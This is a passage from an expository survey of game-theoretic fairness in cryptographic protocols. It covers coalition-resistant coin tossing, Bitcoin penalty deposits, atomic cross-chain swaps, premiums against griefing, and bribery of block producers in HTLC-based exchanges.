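A coalition of three can gain. If Alice colludes with Bob and Carol and forfeits to Bob, the three together get 2 instead of 1.5.

With four parties, two betting on each outcome, no coin-toss protocol is maximin-fair against two colluders. Suppose Alice and Bob bet on opposite outcomes, as do Erin and Carol, and two computers each run one pair's programs. If Alice and Bob's computer could bias the coin toward 0, it would harm Carol, who bet on 1, and if it could bias the coin toward 1, it would harm Erin, who bet on 0. Likewise, any bias by Erin and Carol's computer would harm Alice or Bob. A maximin-fair protocol would therefore give the two computers a coin that neither can bias, which Cleve's theorem rules out. The same argument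 rules out maximin fairness against coalitions of half the parties or more in any group with at least two bets on each side. Smaller coalitions leave an honest majority, and standard protocols can then produce an unbiased coin.

This proof does not apply to CSP fairness, because each half contains one bet on each side and has no reason to bias the coin. Wu and colleagues therefore split the parties into three groups, building on a proof by Chung and colleagues. In one step, they show that a small group cannot bias the coin even toward a result that most of its members dislike. Suppose a group with more bets on 1 could push the coin toward 0. Enough parties who bet on 0 could then join it, follow the protocol and share the winnings. The enlarged coalition would prefer 0 and gain from the bias, which contradicts CSP fairness if the coalition is within the permitted size. A variant of Cleve's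 argument then uses this result and similar conditions on the other groups to reach a contradiction.

Let n₀ be the number of bets on 0 and n₁ the number on 1, with n₁ at least as large as n₀ and more than two parties in all. If n₁ is at least 2.5 times n₀, the largest coalition that a CSP-fair protocol can withstand has n₁ − ⌊n₀/2⌋ members. Otherwise it has ⌊2n₁/3 − n₀/6⌋ + ⌈n₀/2⌉, plus one more if n₀ and n₁ are equal and odd. The table applies these formulas to 20 parties.

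| Bets on 0 and on 1 | Largest coalition under CSP fairness | Largest coalition under maximin fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 8 and 12 | 10 | 9 |
| 6 and 14 | 11 | 9 |
| 4 and 16 | 14 | 9 |
| 2 and 18 | 17 | 9 |
| 1 and 19 | 19 | 10 |

These figures are for malicious coalitions and assume oblivious transfer. CSP fairness becomes easier to achieve as the bets become more one-sided.

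In the case of 4 and 16, the four parties who bet on 0 jointly toss a coin and share it among themselves so that any three can recover it. The sixteen who bet on 1 do the same with a second coin, which any thirteen of them can recover. The four reveal their coin first, then the sixteen reveal theirs, and the result is the XOR of the two. If the coin of the four cannot be recovered, it counts as 0, but if the coin of the sixteen cannot be recovered, the result itself is 0.

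A coalition of 14 cannot control both coins, because that takes 3 + 13 = 16 members. If it controls the coin of the sixteen, it has only one member left, and blocking the other coin takes two. The other coin is therefore random, and so is the result. If the coalition does not control the coin of the sixteen, that coin remains unknown until the last step. The coalition can then interfere only by blocking it, which takes four members who bet on 1. Blocking would make the result 0, which the coalition does not prefer, because at most four of its members bet on 0.

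The other six parties have no such protection from a coalition that wants to do harm. Such a coalition can block the coin of the sixteen and make the result 0 every time, so every honest party who bet on 1 gets nothing.

CSP fairness also depends on the size of the bets. In the duel between Alice and Bob, suppose winning is worth 3 to Bob and 1 to Alice. Together they expect 2 from an honest toss but get 3 if Alice forfeits, so they now gain by colluding. Zhang and Wu (2025) study tosses where the parties can have any preferences in *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences*.

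### Electing a leader

Wu and colleagues report that CSP fairness is possible against coalitions of any size when the parties choose one of themselves as leader and only the leader gets a reward. For example, in a knockout tournament of Blum's coin tosses, a coalition of five among eight players wins with probability 5/8 if it plays honestly, and forfeiting a match to an honest player can only lower that chance. *Game Theoretically Fair Leader Election in O(log log n) Rounds* reduces the number of rounds from the order of log n, as in a tournament of n players, to the order of log log n, but with a slightly weaker, approximate form of fairness.

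## 2014–2026: Deposits, penalties and atomic swaps

Since 2014, cryptographers have used blockchains to hold deposits that a party forfeits by quitting a protocol. Contract signing, unlike a coin toss with a bet on it, has no stake for a quitter to lose, so both parties have to put up money first if quitting is to be penalized.

A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers jointly maintain and extend in blocks. On many blockchains, a user can lock money in a smart contract, a published program that pays the money out when someone meets a stated condition. In *Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions* (Xue and Herlihy, 2021), the parties must trust that the contract does exactly what its code prescribes, and that every valid transaction enters the record and becomes visible to the other parties within a known time Δ.

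The blockchain does not need to determine who is at fault. Everyone can read it, so it cannot hold secrets. The limit Δ brings back the deadlines that Asokan and colleagues wanted to avoid, and it excludes networks with unbounded delays. A block producer who takes a bribe to leave out a transaction breaks the assumption that transactions are included on time.

### Fairness with penalties

Two groups independently used Bitcoin to fine cheaters. The protocol in *Fair Two-Party Computations via Bitcoin Deposits* (Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2013) needed a small change to Bitcoin. The paper named contract signing as an application, in which each party must finish or pay the other a fine. *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols* (Bentov and Kumaresan, 2014) gave a formal definition. It guarantees that an honest party never pays a penalty, and that every honest party receives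 a fixed sum q if a party learns the output and then withholds it.

Their building block is the claim-or-refund deposit. A sender deposits money with a condition and a deadline. The receiver can claim the money by the deadline by publishing data that meet the condition, which also gives the sender the data. Otherwise, the money goes back to the sender. On Bitcoin this takes two transactions.

To sign a contract, Alice and Bob first run a joint computation that is secure with abort. It splits the pair of signatures into two shares, one for each of them, and gives both parties tags for checking the shares. They could then each deposit q for the other to claim by publishing a share. But if Alice deposits first, Bob can skip his own deposit, publish his share and collect her money. She learns the signatures but has paid q for them, although she was honest. Bentov and Kumaresan therefore make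 Bob's claim depend on both shares:

1. Alice deposits q, which Bob can claim before a late deadline by publishing both shares.
2. Bob deposits q, which Alice can claim before an earlier deadline by publishing her share.
3. Alice publishes her share and collects Bob's deposit.
4. Bob publishes both shares and collects Alice's deposit.

Before the third step, neither Alice nor Bob can compute the signatures, and anyone who has made a deposit gets it back. After the third step, only Bob can compute them. If he stops there, Alice keeps his deposit of q and gets her own back.

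Suppose one unit in the contract's payoff table is $1,000. Bob gets $3,000 from finishing and $5,000 from a lone signature, so the deposit must exceed $2,000 to keep him from stopping. The table also covers the case where Bob values a lone signature at $7,000.

| Deposit q | Bob's payoff from stopping, lone signature worth $5,000 | The same, lone signature worth $7,000 | Alice's payoff if he stops |
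|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $7,000 | −$2,000 |
| $2,500 | $2,500 | $4,500 | $500 |
| $5,000 | $0 | $2,000 | $3,000 |

If Bob stops, Alice gets money instead of his signature, whereas the third party in Asokan and colleagues' protocol would have given her a binding contract. Whether the money is enough depends on q, which the definition leaves to the parties. At $2,500 she is better off than if they had never started, but she has lost most of what the contract was worth to her. At $5,000 she doesn't care whether Bob finishes. She can work out that figure from her own payoffs, so a deposit that covers her whole loss protects her even if Bob wants to hurt her, provided that money can replace the contract. To deter Bob, she has to know what it is worth to him to hold her signature without giving his.

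### Who ties up the most money

The obvious extension to three parties fails. Suppose Alice deposits q for Bob, Bob for Carol and Carol for Alice, and each claim requires one more share than the previous one. Alice claims Carol's deposit, and Carol claims Bob's. Then Alice and Bob have all three shares between them. If Bob doesn't claim Alice's deposit, Carol never sees his share. She has paid q and received q, so she gets no compensation.

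Bentov and Kumaresan's solution, the ladder, works for any number n of parties. Every party except the last deposits q for the last party. Then the last party deposits (n − 1)q for the party before it, that party deposits (n − 2)q for the one before it, and so on down to the second party, which deposits q for the first. The parties claim the deposits in the opposite order, and in an honest run everyone gets back as much as they put in.

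The parties get their money back at different times. Suppose ten parties use a penalty of $1,000 and deadlines one day apart, and each claims on the last possible day. If we ignore the time spent making the deposits, the first party is out of pocket by $1,000 for one day and the last by $9,000 for ten days, which is 90 times as much in dollar-days. Friolo, Massacci and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic and Financial Fairness*, call a penalty protocol financially fair if the net present cost of taking part is the same for all honest parties, even when others cheat. Net present cost is what a party pays minus what it receives, with later payments discounted. The ladder is therefore not financially fair, although it satisfies the definition of fairness with penalties.

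### A swap across two blockchains

If Alice and Bob are trading coins on the same blockchain, one contract can hold both amounts and exchange them in a single step. This doesn't work if their coins are on different blockchains, because no contract can access both. According to *Enhancing Blockchain Cross Chain Interoperability* (2025), a user called TierNolan proposed a solution on the Bitcointalk forum in 2013, and it remained largely theoretical for four years.

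The solution uses hashed time-lock contracts (HTLCs), which are claim-or-refund deposits whose condition is a secret with a given hash. Han, Lin and Yu (2019), in *On the optionality and fairness of Atomic Swaps*, give 48 and 24 hours as the default deadlines:

1. Alice picks a secret s and locks her coins on the first blockchain. Bob can claim them with s within 48 hours, and after that she can take them back.
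2. Bob checks her contract and locks his coins on the second blockchain under the same hash. Alice can claim them with s within 24 hours.
3. Alice claims Bob's coins, which publishes s.
4. Bob copies s and claims Alice's coins.

The contract holding Bob's coins must expire first. If both contracts expired at the same time, Alice could claim his coins just before then and leave him no time to claim hers. If his expired later, she could wait for her own refund and then use s to take his coins as well. With the default deadlines, Bob has at least 24 hours to claim her coins after she reveals s. If he doesn't claim them in that time, he loses his own coins through carelessness.

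Herlihy's *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps* (2018) extended the method to larger groups. In its example, Carol wants to sell her Cadillac for bitcoin, Alice wants to buy it with another currency, and Bob will trade bitcoin for that currency. Alice's contract with Bob expires after 6Δ, Bob's with Carol after 5Δ, and Carol's with Alice after 4Δ. Alice uses the secret to take the car, Carol then uses it to take the bitcoin, and Bob collects Alice's currency last. Each has at least Δ to act after the secret is revealed. If Δ is 12 hours, the contracts expire after 72, 60 and 48 hours.

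Herlihy calls a swap protocol atomic if it meets three conditions:

- All transfers happen if everyone follows the protocol.
- Nobody who follows it ends up worse off, whatever a coalition of the others does.
- No coalition can gain by deviating.

The second condition protects honest parties from loss, as complete fairness does, and the third is an equilibrium. Herlihy proved that the first two imply the third if a chain of transfers leads from every party to every other. With two parties, the argument is essentially Buttyán and colleagues' proof that fairness implies rationality. It similarly assumes that everyone prefers the swap to no swap, since otherwise they would not have agreed to it. Prices can change within 48 hours, though, which could reverse that preference. Herlihy also sets aside, in a footnote, the inconvenience of having assets locked up.

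### The free option

Suppose the coins on each side are worth $10,000 when Alice and Bob agree to swap. Once Bob has locked his, Alice can watch the market for up to 24 hours. If his coins rise to $10,400, she claims them and gains $400. If they fall to $9,600, she lets the contracts expire and loses nothing. The swap is atomic in either case, but if the two outcomes are equally likely, she expects to gain $200 and he expects to lose the same amount.

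Alice has the same kind of free option as the stockbroker in Chadha and colleagues' contract-signing example. In finance, an option to buy at any time up to a deadline is an American call option, and its buyer pays the seller a premium. Han and colleagues show that an atomic swap gives Alice such an option without a premium. Using a standard option-pricing model, they estimate the missing premium at 2 to 3 per cent of the value of the assets for cryptocurrencies, and about 0.3 per cent for shares and state-issued currencies, which fluctuate less.

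Bob also has a choice, earlier in the swap. After Alice locks her coins, he can wait to see how the price moves and lock his own only if the deal still suits him. *Towards faster settlement in HTLC-based Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps* (2022) describes both parties delaying, Bob before he locks his coins and Alice until just before his contract expires.

### Griefing

A party can also abandon a swap for reasons unrelated to the price. In griefing, one party leads another to lock up assets and then walks away. If Bob agrees to a swap and never locks his coins, Alice cannot use hers for 48 hours, and Bob loses nothing. Alice can do the same to Bob for up to 24 hours, but she must first put her own coins under a 48-hour lock. Anyone who locked coins gets them back, so atomicity again holds.

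Xue and Herlihy call an abandoned swap a sore loser attack, whatever the motive. They argue that no protocol can prevent it completely, because someone has to deposit first, and at that moment the others have put up nothing from which a contract could compensate that person. But the first deposit can be small. Alice may refuse to risk having 100 tokens frozen for 48 hours but accept that risk for one token.

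### Premiums for locked funds

Han and colleagues added a premium that Alice pays to Bob, but this leaves her unprotected if he walks away. Xue and Herlihy protect both sides. They call a swap hedged if every party who follows the protocol and locks assets that nobody claims receives compensation that the party considers sufficient.

Suppose Bob wants $200 in compensation if Alice abandons the swap, and Alice wants $100 if Bob does. Before they lock the coins they are swapping, Alice deposits $300 on Bob's blockchain, and Bob deposits $100 on hers.

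| Who quits | Alice's $300 | Bob's $100 | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Returned | Returned | No payment |
| Bob, after Alice has locked her coins | Returned | Goes to Alice | Bob pays Alice $100 |
| Alice, after Bob has locked his coins | Goes to Bob | Goes to Alice | Alice pays Bob $200 |

Alice has to deposit the sum of the two premiums because the contract on her blockchain cannot read Bob's blockchain. It can detect only that nobody has claimed her coins, so it pays her Bob's $100 premium even when she is the one who quit. The extra $100 in her deposit reimburses him.

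The stated aim is to compensate the honest party more than to deter the other. With these numbers, Alice still quits when Bob's coins fall to $9,600, because quitting saves her $400 and costs her $200. If the two prices are equally likely, she expects to gain $100 (½ × 400 − ½ × 200) at Bob's expense. A premium that she recovers when the swap succeeds would have to be $400, the full size of the price move, to make the option worthless. If Bob kept the premium whether or not the swap succeeded, $200 would be enough. Han and colleagues offer both kinds, the first for exchanging currencies and the second for parties who want to trade an option. The right amount for either kind depends on how far prices might move before the deadline.

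The two sides may not agree on a premium, because Alice may want more compensation for a large sum than Bob is willing to risk. In that case, Xue and Herlihy use smaller premiums to protect the larger ones. If each premium is about 1 per cent of what it protects, a swap of $1 million needs a premium of $10,000, which a $100 premium can protect. An older proposal by Robinson splits the swap into many tiny ones, much like Sandholm's instalments, but this works only for divisible assets.

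Premiums extend the time a swap can take. The last deadline falls after 3Δ in Xue and Herlihy's plain swap and after 6Δ in the hedged version, or 36 and 72 hours if Δ is 12 hours. Nadahalli, Khabbazian and Wattenhofer object in *Grief-free Atomic Swaps* that the premium may be locked up for even longer than the coins it protects. The deposits also add transactions, each with a fee. Singh, Ribeiro and Mandal's *4-Swap* reduces the number to four, the same as in a plain swap, and is also designed to withstand bribery.

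### Blockchains that only check signatures

Some blockchains do not support HTLCs. Universal swaps, introduced in 2022, require only that each blockchain can check signatures. They use adaptor signatures, which are incomplete until someone supplies a secret, and publishing the completed signature reveals that secret. To get a refund, a party solves a puzzle that takes a known amount of computation. The puzzle resembles the commitment in Syverson's exchange.

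In these swaps, a claim stays valid after its deadline passes, so it can compete with the refund. Ni, Tian and Xu identified this problem, which others call the timeout race attack, in *Warning! Timeout 𝑇 Cannot Protect You From Losing Coins*. If Alice claims late and Bob's refund is recorded first, her claim may already have revealed the secret, which lets him take her coins as well. Premiums make this worse by adding deadlines that may overlap with those for the coins.

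*HedgeSwap* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by making the premium's refund depend on a secret instead of a deadline. It compensates a party who follows the rules if nobody claims that party's locked asset, the same guarantee as Xue and Herlihy's protocol but without contracts. When the two parties cannot agree on a premium, a second version raises it over several rounds. Five rounds take under 1.3 seconds to compute, and the basic version cuts blockchain fees by a factor of about 2.7 compared with hedged swaps that use contracts.

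*GumSwap* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the same guarantee for larger groups. In such groups, a cheater could try to escape the premium if several refunds of the same asset were valid at once, so the protocol moves the assets from stage to stage to keep at most one refund valid at any time. It works only for a particular class of trading networks, but universal swaps between several parties require that class anyway. Neither protocol determines how large a premium should be, so the parties still have to put a price on the delay.

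Rösler, Schambach and Thomas (2026), in *Atomic Swaps with Relaxed Assumptions*, reduce the demands on the blockchains differently, by requiring only one of the two to support timed transactions. If each party acts in its own interest, either the swap goes through or both get refunds. This claim depends on the parties' motives, unlike Herlihy's second condition.

### The fee for starting

Blockchains charge for transactions, so even a completed swap costs money. In *Formalizing Cost Fairness for Two-Party Exchange Protocols using Game Theory*, Lohr, Skiba and colleagues (2022) examined FairSwap, a protocol for selling data on the Ethereum blockchain. The seller first publishes a contract, which Lohr and colleagues say cost about $349.20 in fees on 17 December 2021. If the buyer then disappears, the seller keeps the data but loses the fee, so ten fake buyers would have cost a seller almost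 $3,500.

The cost depends on the version of the contract. Lohr and colleagues attach the $349.20 to the 1.05 million units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computation, that FairSwap's designers reported. At the prices Lohr and colleagues list, that much gas would have cost about $244. The $349.20 matches the 1.5 million units that Lohr and colleagues measured themselves after fixing minor bugs.

They adapt Buttyán and Hubaux's model by adding fees, deposits and compensation to each party's payoff. An exchange protocol is cost-fair to Alice if, whatever Bob does, she can follow the protocol in a way that leaves her with a payoff of at least 0. It is fully cost-fair if it is also cost-fair to Bob.

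No protocol can be cost-fair to the party who starts if every move costs something and the other party can leave at any time. To prove this, suppose Alice starts and Bob leaves at once. Alice has paid a fee and received nothing. Compensation can come only from deposits, and Bob has not made one, so any money the contract pays her is her own and her payoff is negative. When the parties move one after the other, one of them has to start, so full cost fairness is impossible.

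Asking Bob for a deposit first shifts the problem to him, because he then pays the first fee and Alice can leave. A protocol can still be cost-fair to the second party if the first party includes a deposit in the first move. Lohr and colleagues conclude that full cost fairness would require a blockchain that accepts initial deposits without a fee, which the operators of a private blockchain could arrange.

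## 2019–2025: Bribed block producers and payments from outside the protocol

HTLCs and the swaps built on them are safe only if a valid transaction reaches the blockchain before its deadline. Block producers choose which waiting transactions enter the next block, normally those with the highest fees, but they can also take bribes to leave one out.

### What it costs to keep Alice's claim out

Suppose Alice and Bob are swapping coins worth $10,000 on each side. Alice publishes her claim to Bob's coins 24 hours before his refund opens and offers a $5 fee. The claim contains her secret s, which Bob can read while the claim waits in a public pool for a block producer to include it. He uses s to collect Alice's coins on the other blockchain, and he offers every producer on his own blockchain slightly more than $5 to ignore her claim. After 24 hours he takes his refund and has both sets of coins.

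A producer who ignores the claim gives up its fee f, so Bob has to pay a little more than f for each of the T blocks until the refund opens. The bribes are worth paying if

v > f × T,

where v is the value of the coins he recovers. Bitcoin produces a block about every ten minutes, so 24 hours is 144 blocks. The bribes come to about $720 and leave Bob $9,280 ahead. Awathare (2025), in *Decentralized Exchange that Mitigate a Bribery Attack*, also counts one extra bribe, the fee on the refund and the cost of publishing the contract that pays the bribes.

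Alice could make the bribe too expensive for Bob by offering a fee of $70, since every dollar she adds to her fee adds $144 to his bribe. A deadline of more than 2,000 blocks, or about two weeks, would have the same effect. If she instead waits to see how prices move and claims in the last hour, only six blocks remain and Bob needs about $30. Alice can also use the attack against Bob. Once she has claimed his coins, she can bribe the producers on the blockchain holding her coins to ignore his claim until she can take her refund.

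The condition makes long deadlines look safe. In 2019 Winzer, Herd and Faust found that producers could settle on all taking the bribes or all refusing them. Bob's bribe had to grow exponentially with the deadline to make taking it each producer's best choice whatever the others did. Tsabary, Yechieli and colleagues removed this dependence in *MAD-HTLC* (2020) by assuming that producers know one another's incentives and reason backwards from the deadline.

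In their version Bob pays once, through a large fee b on his refund. The producer of the last block before the refund opens can include Alice's claim and earn f. If it leaves the claim out, it has a chance λ, equal to its share of all blocks, of producing the next block and collecting b, so it leaves the claim out if λb > f. If that holds for every producer, the producer of the block before expects the claim to be left out and faces the same choice, and so on back to the moment when Alice published her claim. If Alice's fee is $5 and the smallest producer makes 1 per cent of all blocks, a refund fee just above $500 is enough, whether the deadline is a day or a week away. A producer with 0.01 per cent would still include Alice's claim, but it has only a 1.4 per cent chance of making a block within 24 hours, and about 10 per cent within a week.

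Tsabary and colleagues looked for contracts on Bitcoin and Ethereum where a bribe would have been profitable. In one case, a $2 bribe could have won more than $25,000 in a payment channel, which lets two parties pay each other without recording every payment on the blockchain. The cases they found were opportunities for bribery, not recorded thefts. They also changed the standard Bitcoin program to take such bribes, using only 150 lines of code. Most Bitcoin producers at the time ran software that did little to maximize their income, but Tsabary and colleagues expected this to change as competition for space in blocks grew.

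### Letting producers seize the money

The proposed remedies start with a single contract in which Bob pays Alice for a secret, s. In MAD-HTLC (MAD stands for "mutual assured destruction"), Bob also picks a secret, r. Alice can claim the payment with s, and after the deadline Bob can take it back with r. Anyone who presents both secrets can take the payment. If Alice has published s and Bob requests a refund, his request reveals r, so a block producer gains more by taking the payment than by including his request.

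Bob can no longer gain by asking for a refund, but he might still ask so that a producer gets the money instead of Alice. To deter this, he must also deposit collateral, which he gets back after the deadline unless somebody presents both secrets. In the model of Tsabary and colleagues, any collateral above zero is enough, because Bob hurts Alice only when it costs him nothing. If hurting her were worth $200 to him, collateral of $100 would not stop him.

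Wadhwa, Stöter and colleagues (2023), in *He-HTLC*, found that the producer's right to seize the money makes a new attack possible. Suppose the price is $10,000 and the collateral $1,000. In an honest run, Alice gets $10,000 and Bob gets his $1,000 back. A producer who knows both secrets gets $11,000, so it can buy r from Bob for $1,500 and keep $9,500, while Alice gets nothing. Wadhwa and colleagues call this reverse bribery, because the producer bribes the user.

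Bob and the producer need a fair exchange to carry out the cheat, because Bob will not reveal r before the producer pays and the producer will not pay without r. Bob sends the producer only the hash of a transaction that would give the producer the money, with a proof that the transaction is correct. The producer prepares a block that contains the hash and a payment to Bob. Bob then adds the transaction and publishes the block, so either both are paid in that block or neither is.

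Tsabary and colleagues had assumed that block producers choose the most profitable transactions available but make no offers themselves. Wadhwa and colleagues report that by 2021, producers with 99.9 per cent of Ethereum's mining power had joined private services that sell special treatment of transactions.

In their own contract, He-HTLC, whoever presents both secrets gets only the collateral, and the contract burns the price, so nobody can ever spend it. Bob and a producer can then seize only $1,000, which Bob would have got back anyway, so they gain nothing by colluding. But the smaller prize would make ordinary bribes attractive again, since a producer prefers a $1,500 bribe to a $1,000 seizure. Bob must therefore reveal r several blocks before he can collect his refund. Every producer of a block in that period can seize $1,000, so Bob has to pay each of them at least that much. If he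 has to wait 11 blocks, the bribes use up the whole $11,000. He can deposit less collateral if he accepts a longer wait.

Awathare describes an attack on He-HTLC by block producers alone. They ignore Alice's claim until the deadline. Bob then asks for his refund, and the producer who now has both secrets seizes the collateral and shares it with the others. At $5 per block for 144 blocks, the producers give up $720 in fees to seize $1,000. Alice loses her payment and Bob his collateral, although both followed the rules. The attack works only if Bob asks for a refund after Alice has revealed s. He would not do so if he had seen her claim in the public pool, so the attack is mainly a threat when Alice sends her claim privately to a producer or Bob checks only finished blocks.

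Awathare's alternative, DEMBA, gives producers nothing to seize. Both parties deposit collateral, and Alice has two secrets. If she reveals the first, she gets the payment; if she reveals the second, Bob gets it back; and if she reveals both, the contract burns it. An honest Alice burns the payment only if Bob has bribed producers to suppress her claim.

### Rapidash: fairness with producers in the coalition

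These contracts each respond to particular attacks. *Rapidash* (2025), by Chung, Masserova and colleagues, instead starts from a definition, adapted from CSP fairness in coin tossing, that covers every kind of agreement between a user and block producers. (This is a different Chung from the one who worked on coin tossing in 2018.)

A coalition here may include Alice or Bob, but not both, along with block producers who together make up to a share γ of all blocks. Its members know each other's secrets and may sign any side agreement, including one a court would enforce. The exchange is γ-CSP-fair if, except with negligible probability, no such coalition can raise its expected joint payoff by deviating from the protocol while everyone else follows it.

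Bob deposits the price v and collateral c, and the contract works as follows:

- If Alice publishes s, she gets v and Bob gets c back.
- If she has not done so by a deadline, Bob can publish r to request a refund.
- He receives v + c after a further wait of W blocks.
- Until someone has collected the collateral, anyone who presents both s and r gets a reward e, and the contract burns the rest.

The proof takes three conditions: e < v, e < c and

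γᵂ ≤ c/(c + v).

(The theorem as printed has the second inequality reversed, but the proof needs it in this direction.)

If Alice colludes with producers, they can get v by publishing s, or e by presenting both secrets, and e is smaller. Producers who collude with neither Alice nor Bob cannot burn anything, because an honest Bob never publishes r once Alice has published s.

A coalition with Bob in it can profit only if he recovers his deposit after Alice has published s. His request reveals r, so any producer outside the coalition who makes one of the next W blocks will collect the reward and burn the deposit. The coalition makes all W blocks with probability p, which is at most γᵂ. If it succeeds, it gains v compared with an honest run, and if it fails, it loses c. Trying is worthwhile only if

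p × v > (1 − p) × c,

which means that p must exceed c/(c + v), and the third condition rules this out.

Suppose the price and the collateral are both $10,000 and the coalition makes 90 per cent of all blocks. With a wait of six blocks, it succeeds 53 per cent of the time and expects to gain about $630. With seven blocks, it succeeds 48 per cent of the time and expects to lose about $430. If Bob deposits only $1,000 in collateral, the wait has to be 23 blocks. At the higher collateral, a wait of one block is enough if the coalition makes 49.9 per cent of blocks, but the wait must be 693 blocks, nearly five days on Bitcoin, if it makes 99.9 per cent. These figures assume that messages arrive instantly, so the wait must also cover any delay. Chung and colleagues estimate that He-HTLC would need 11 blocks where their protocol needs seven.

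### Why not every producer joins

The definition assumes that some producers stay outside the coalition. If Bob could recruit all of them, he would get s without paying Alice. With a plain HTLC, he can recruit them all by promising to share almost the whole price among the producers who ignore Alice's claim, since none of them does better by refusing.

In Rapidash, a small block producer may earn more outside the coalition than inside it. Suppose it makes 1 per cent of blocks and W is seven. Inside the coalition, its fair share of $10,000 is $100. Outside, it has a 6.8 per cent chance of making at least one of the seven blocks and collecting the reward e, so its expected payoff is more than $100 if e is above about $1,470. The reward must therefore be large enough to make defecting worthwhile but smaller than the collateral, so that Bob does not profit from triggering the burn himself.

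MAD-HTLC breaks up a coalition of all producers even more effectively, because a defector can seize the whole price. But the chance to seize it also makes small coalitions profitable. If Bob makes 10 per cent of blocks himself, he has a one in ten chance of making the block that follows Alice's claim. He can then use both secrets to take the price back, having learned s for free.

### Two fair exchanges can make an unfair swap

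A simple way to build a swap is to combine two of these exchanges, one on each blockchain, with the same s opening both. Both parties also have a refund secret. Chung and colleagues found that this combination is not CSP-fair, even though each exchange is.

In their attack, Alice withholds s and takes back her own coins. When Bob requests a refund of his, she has block producers delay the request while she claims his coins with s. In the single exchange, Bob has what he paid for once s is public, but in the swap s only unlocks Alice's coins, which she has already taken back. The threat of a burn does not deter her, because the contract she claims from holds only Bob's money.

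Suppose the reward for burning is $2,000, and Alice offers $2,200 to the producer who includes her claim. A producer who makes 10 per cent of blocks expects to earn $220 by helping her, far more than the fee on Bob's request. Alice gets coins worth $10,000 for $2,200 and has already recovered her own.

A protocol can deter this by letting anyone who has both refund secrets burn Alice's deposit, since Bob reveals his when she withholds s. But this rule can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose congestion delays her deposit, Bob gives up and publishes his refund secret, and then his computer fails. When her deposit arrives, she cannot recover it without revealing her own refund secret, which would let anyone burn it. The protocol would then lack dropout resilience, Chung and colleagues' term for the guarantee that an honest party loses nothing if the other party, also honest, disappears.

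Their final protocol adds another secret, which Alice needs to claim Bob's coins. Bob publishes it only after the blockchains have recorded both deposits. If the deposits are late, he does not publish it and can safely release Alice's deposit with a message that contains no secret. Once he has published it, any refund request from him shows that Alice withheld s, and the burn rule can apply. The protocol requires collateral from Alice on her own blockchain and from Bob on both.

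The protocol still lets either party walk away. If prices change and Alice no longer wants the swap, she can get her money back at no cost, so she keeps her free option. Singh and colleagues compare it with other swaps:

| Swap | Deters griefing | Deters bribes from users | Deters bribes from producers | Transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plain HTLCs | No | No | No | 4 |
| Xue and Herlihy | Yes | No | No | 6 |
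| Nadahalli and colleagues | Yes | No | No | 5 |
| Chung and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Singh and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |

4-Swap, by Singh and colleagues, uses four transactions because it combines coins and premiums in one deposit per blockchain, with a threat of destruction similar to MAD-HTLC's. Their analysis explicitly excludes reverse bribery and assumes that losing any premium outweighs whatever a party gains from the exchange, so the result depends on how much each party wants the swap.

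### Paying Alice to burn Bob's money

Rapidash's guarantee holds only if nobody outside the exchange has a stake in how it ends. Suppose again that, in its exchange of a secret for coins, the price and the collateral are $10,000 each and the reward for burning is $2,000. The secret is worth $12,000 to Bob. If Alice publishes it, she gets $10,000 and Bob gains a net $2,000.

Alice can instead withhold s until Bob publishes r to request his refund, and then present both secrets herself. She gets $2,000, and the contract burns the other $18,000. Bob learns the secret but loses his entire $20,000 deposit, which leaves him $8,000 worse off than before the exchange. Alice gives up $8,000 of income, so a rival of Bob's has to pay her only slightly more than that to make this worth her while. An outsider who pays slightly more than the full price leaves her $2,000 ahead.

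With a plain HTLC and honest block producers, Alice could only have made Bob wait for his refund. When Bob also posts collateral to deter him from cheating, Alice can destroy that collateral.

In *Fairness in the Wild*, Chung, Masserova and colleagues (2025) redesigned the swap to account for such payments. They count money as an external incentive if an outsider supplies it, or if it comes from a contract that existed before the exchange began, such as a bet on the contents of a future block. As evidence that these incentives matter, they cite reported losses of more than $400 million in 2022 from attacks on oracles, services that supply blockchains with outside data. Traders whose profits depend on the data have a reason to falsify it.

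### Bounded maximin fairness

Maximin fairness protects honest parties even from a coalition that hurts itself, so it would cover external incentives of any size. Chung and colleagues do not know whether any protocol can achieve it for swaps when block producers may collude with users.

They define a weaker notion, bounded maximin fairness, which limits the total external incentive to E. The coalition may produce up to a share α of all blocks and may use any efficient strategy that is not "blatantly irrational". A protocol meets the definition if honest participants facing any such coalition end with a payoff of at least 0, except with negligible probability.

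A strategy is blatantly irrational if one can efficiently find another that pays the coalition strictly more. The proof assumes only that the coalition avoids such strategies, not that it uses its best one, because external incentives can depend on the blockchain in arbitrarily complicated ways and finding the best response may be computationally infeasible. The proof then only has to show that every strategy that could harm an honest party is blatantly irrational. In their protocol, the better strategy is to stop sending messages.

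The floor of 0 means that an honest party does no worse than by staying out, whereas the coin-toss version protects the payoff from an honest run. A motivating example from Chung and colleagues shows the difference. Alice, who trades on an exchange, needs bitcoin, and her competitor Eve pays Bob to keep her from getting it in time. Under bounded maximin fairness, Bob cannot make Alice lose her coins, but he can take Eve's money and never make his deposit, so Alice gets her own coins back but misses her trade.

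To meet the definition, both parties deposit collateral on both blockchains, so that whoever sets off a burn loses money too. The protocol must also prevent a strategic party from tricking an honest one into setting off a burn. In Rapidash's single exchange, Bob could publish r before making his deposit. Alice, following the protocol, would then publish s, and any block producer could use the two secrets to burn the deposit.

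The new contract therefore adds a burn rule that needs only r. Anyone can switch this rule off, but only after both deposits are in place. If Bob publishes r early, he now puts his own deposit at risk before Alice has done anything. The swap uses the same mechanism on each blockchain.

### How much collateral a bribe requires

The size of the collateral follows from comparing two choices. Suppose Alice's coins are worth x to Bob and his own are worth y, and his coalition is about to send a message that allows others to burn the deposits. Producers outside the coalition carry out the burn with probability at least 1 − α. On Bob's blockchain, Bob can then end with at most

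x − y − c + E,

where c is his collateral there. If the coalition avoids the burn, he can end with at most x + E, because he may get both sets of coins. If he stops sending messages instead, he loses at most y. Stopping is therefore better whenever

c > (x + αy + E)/(1 − α).

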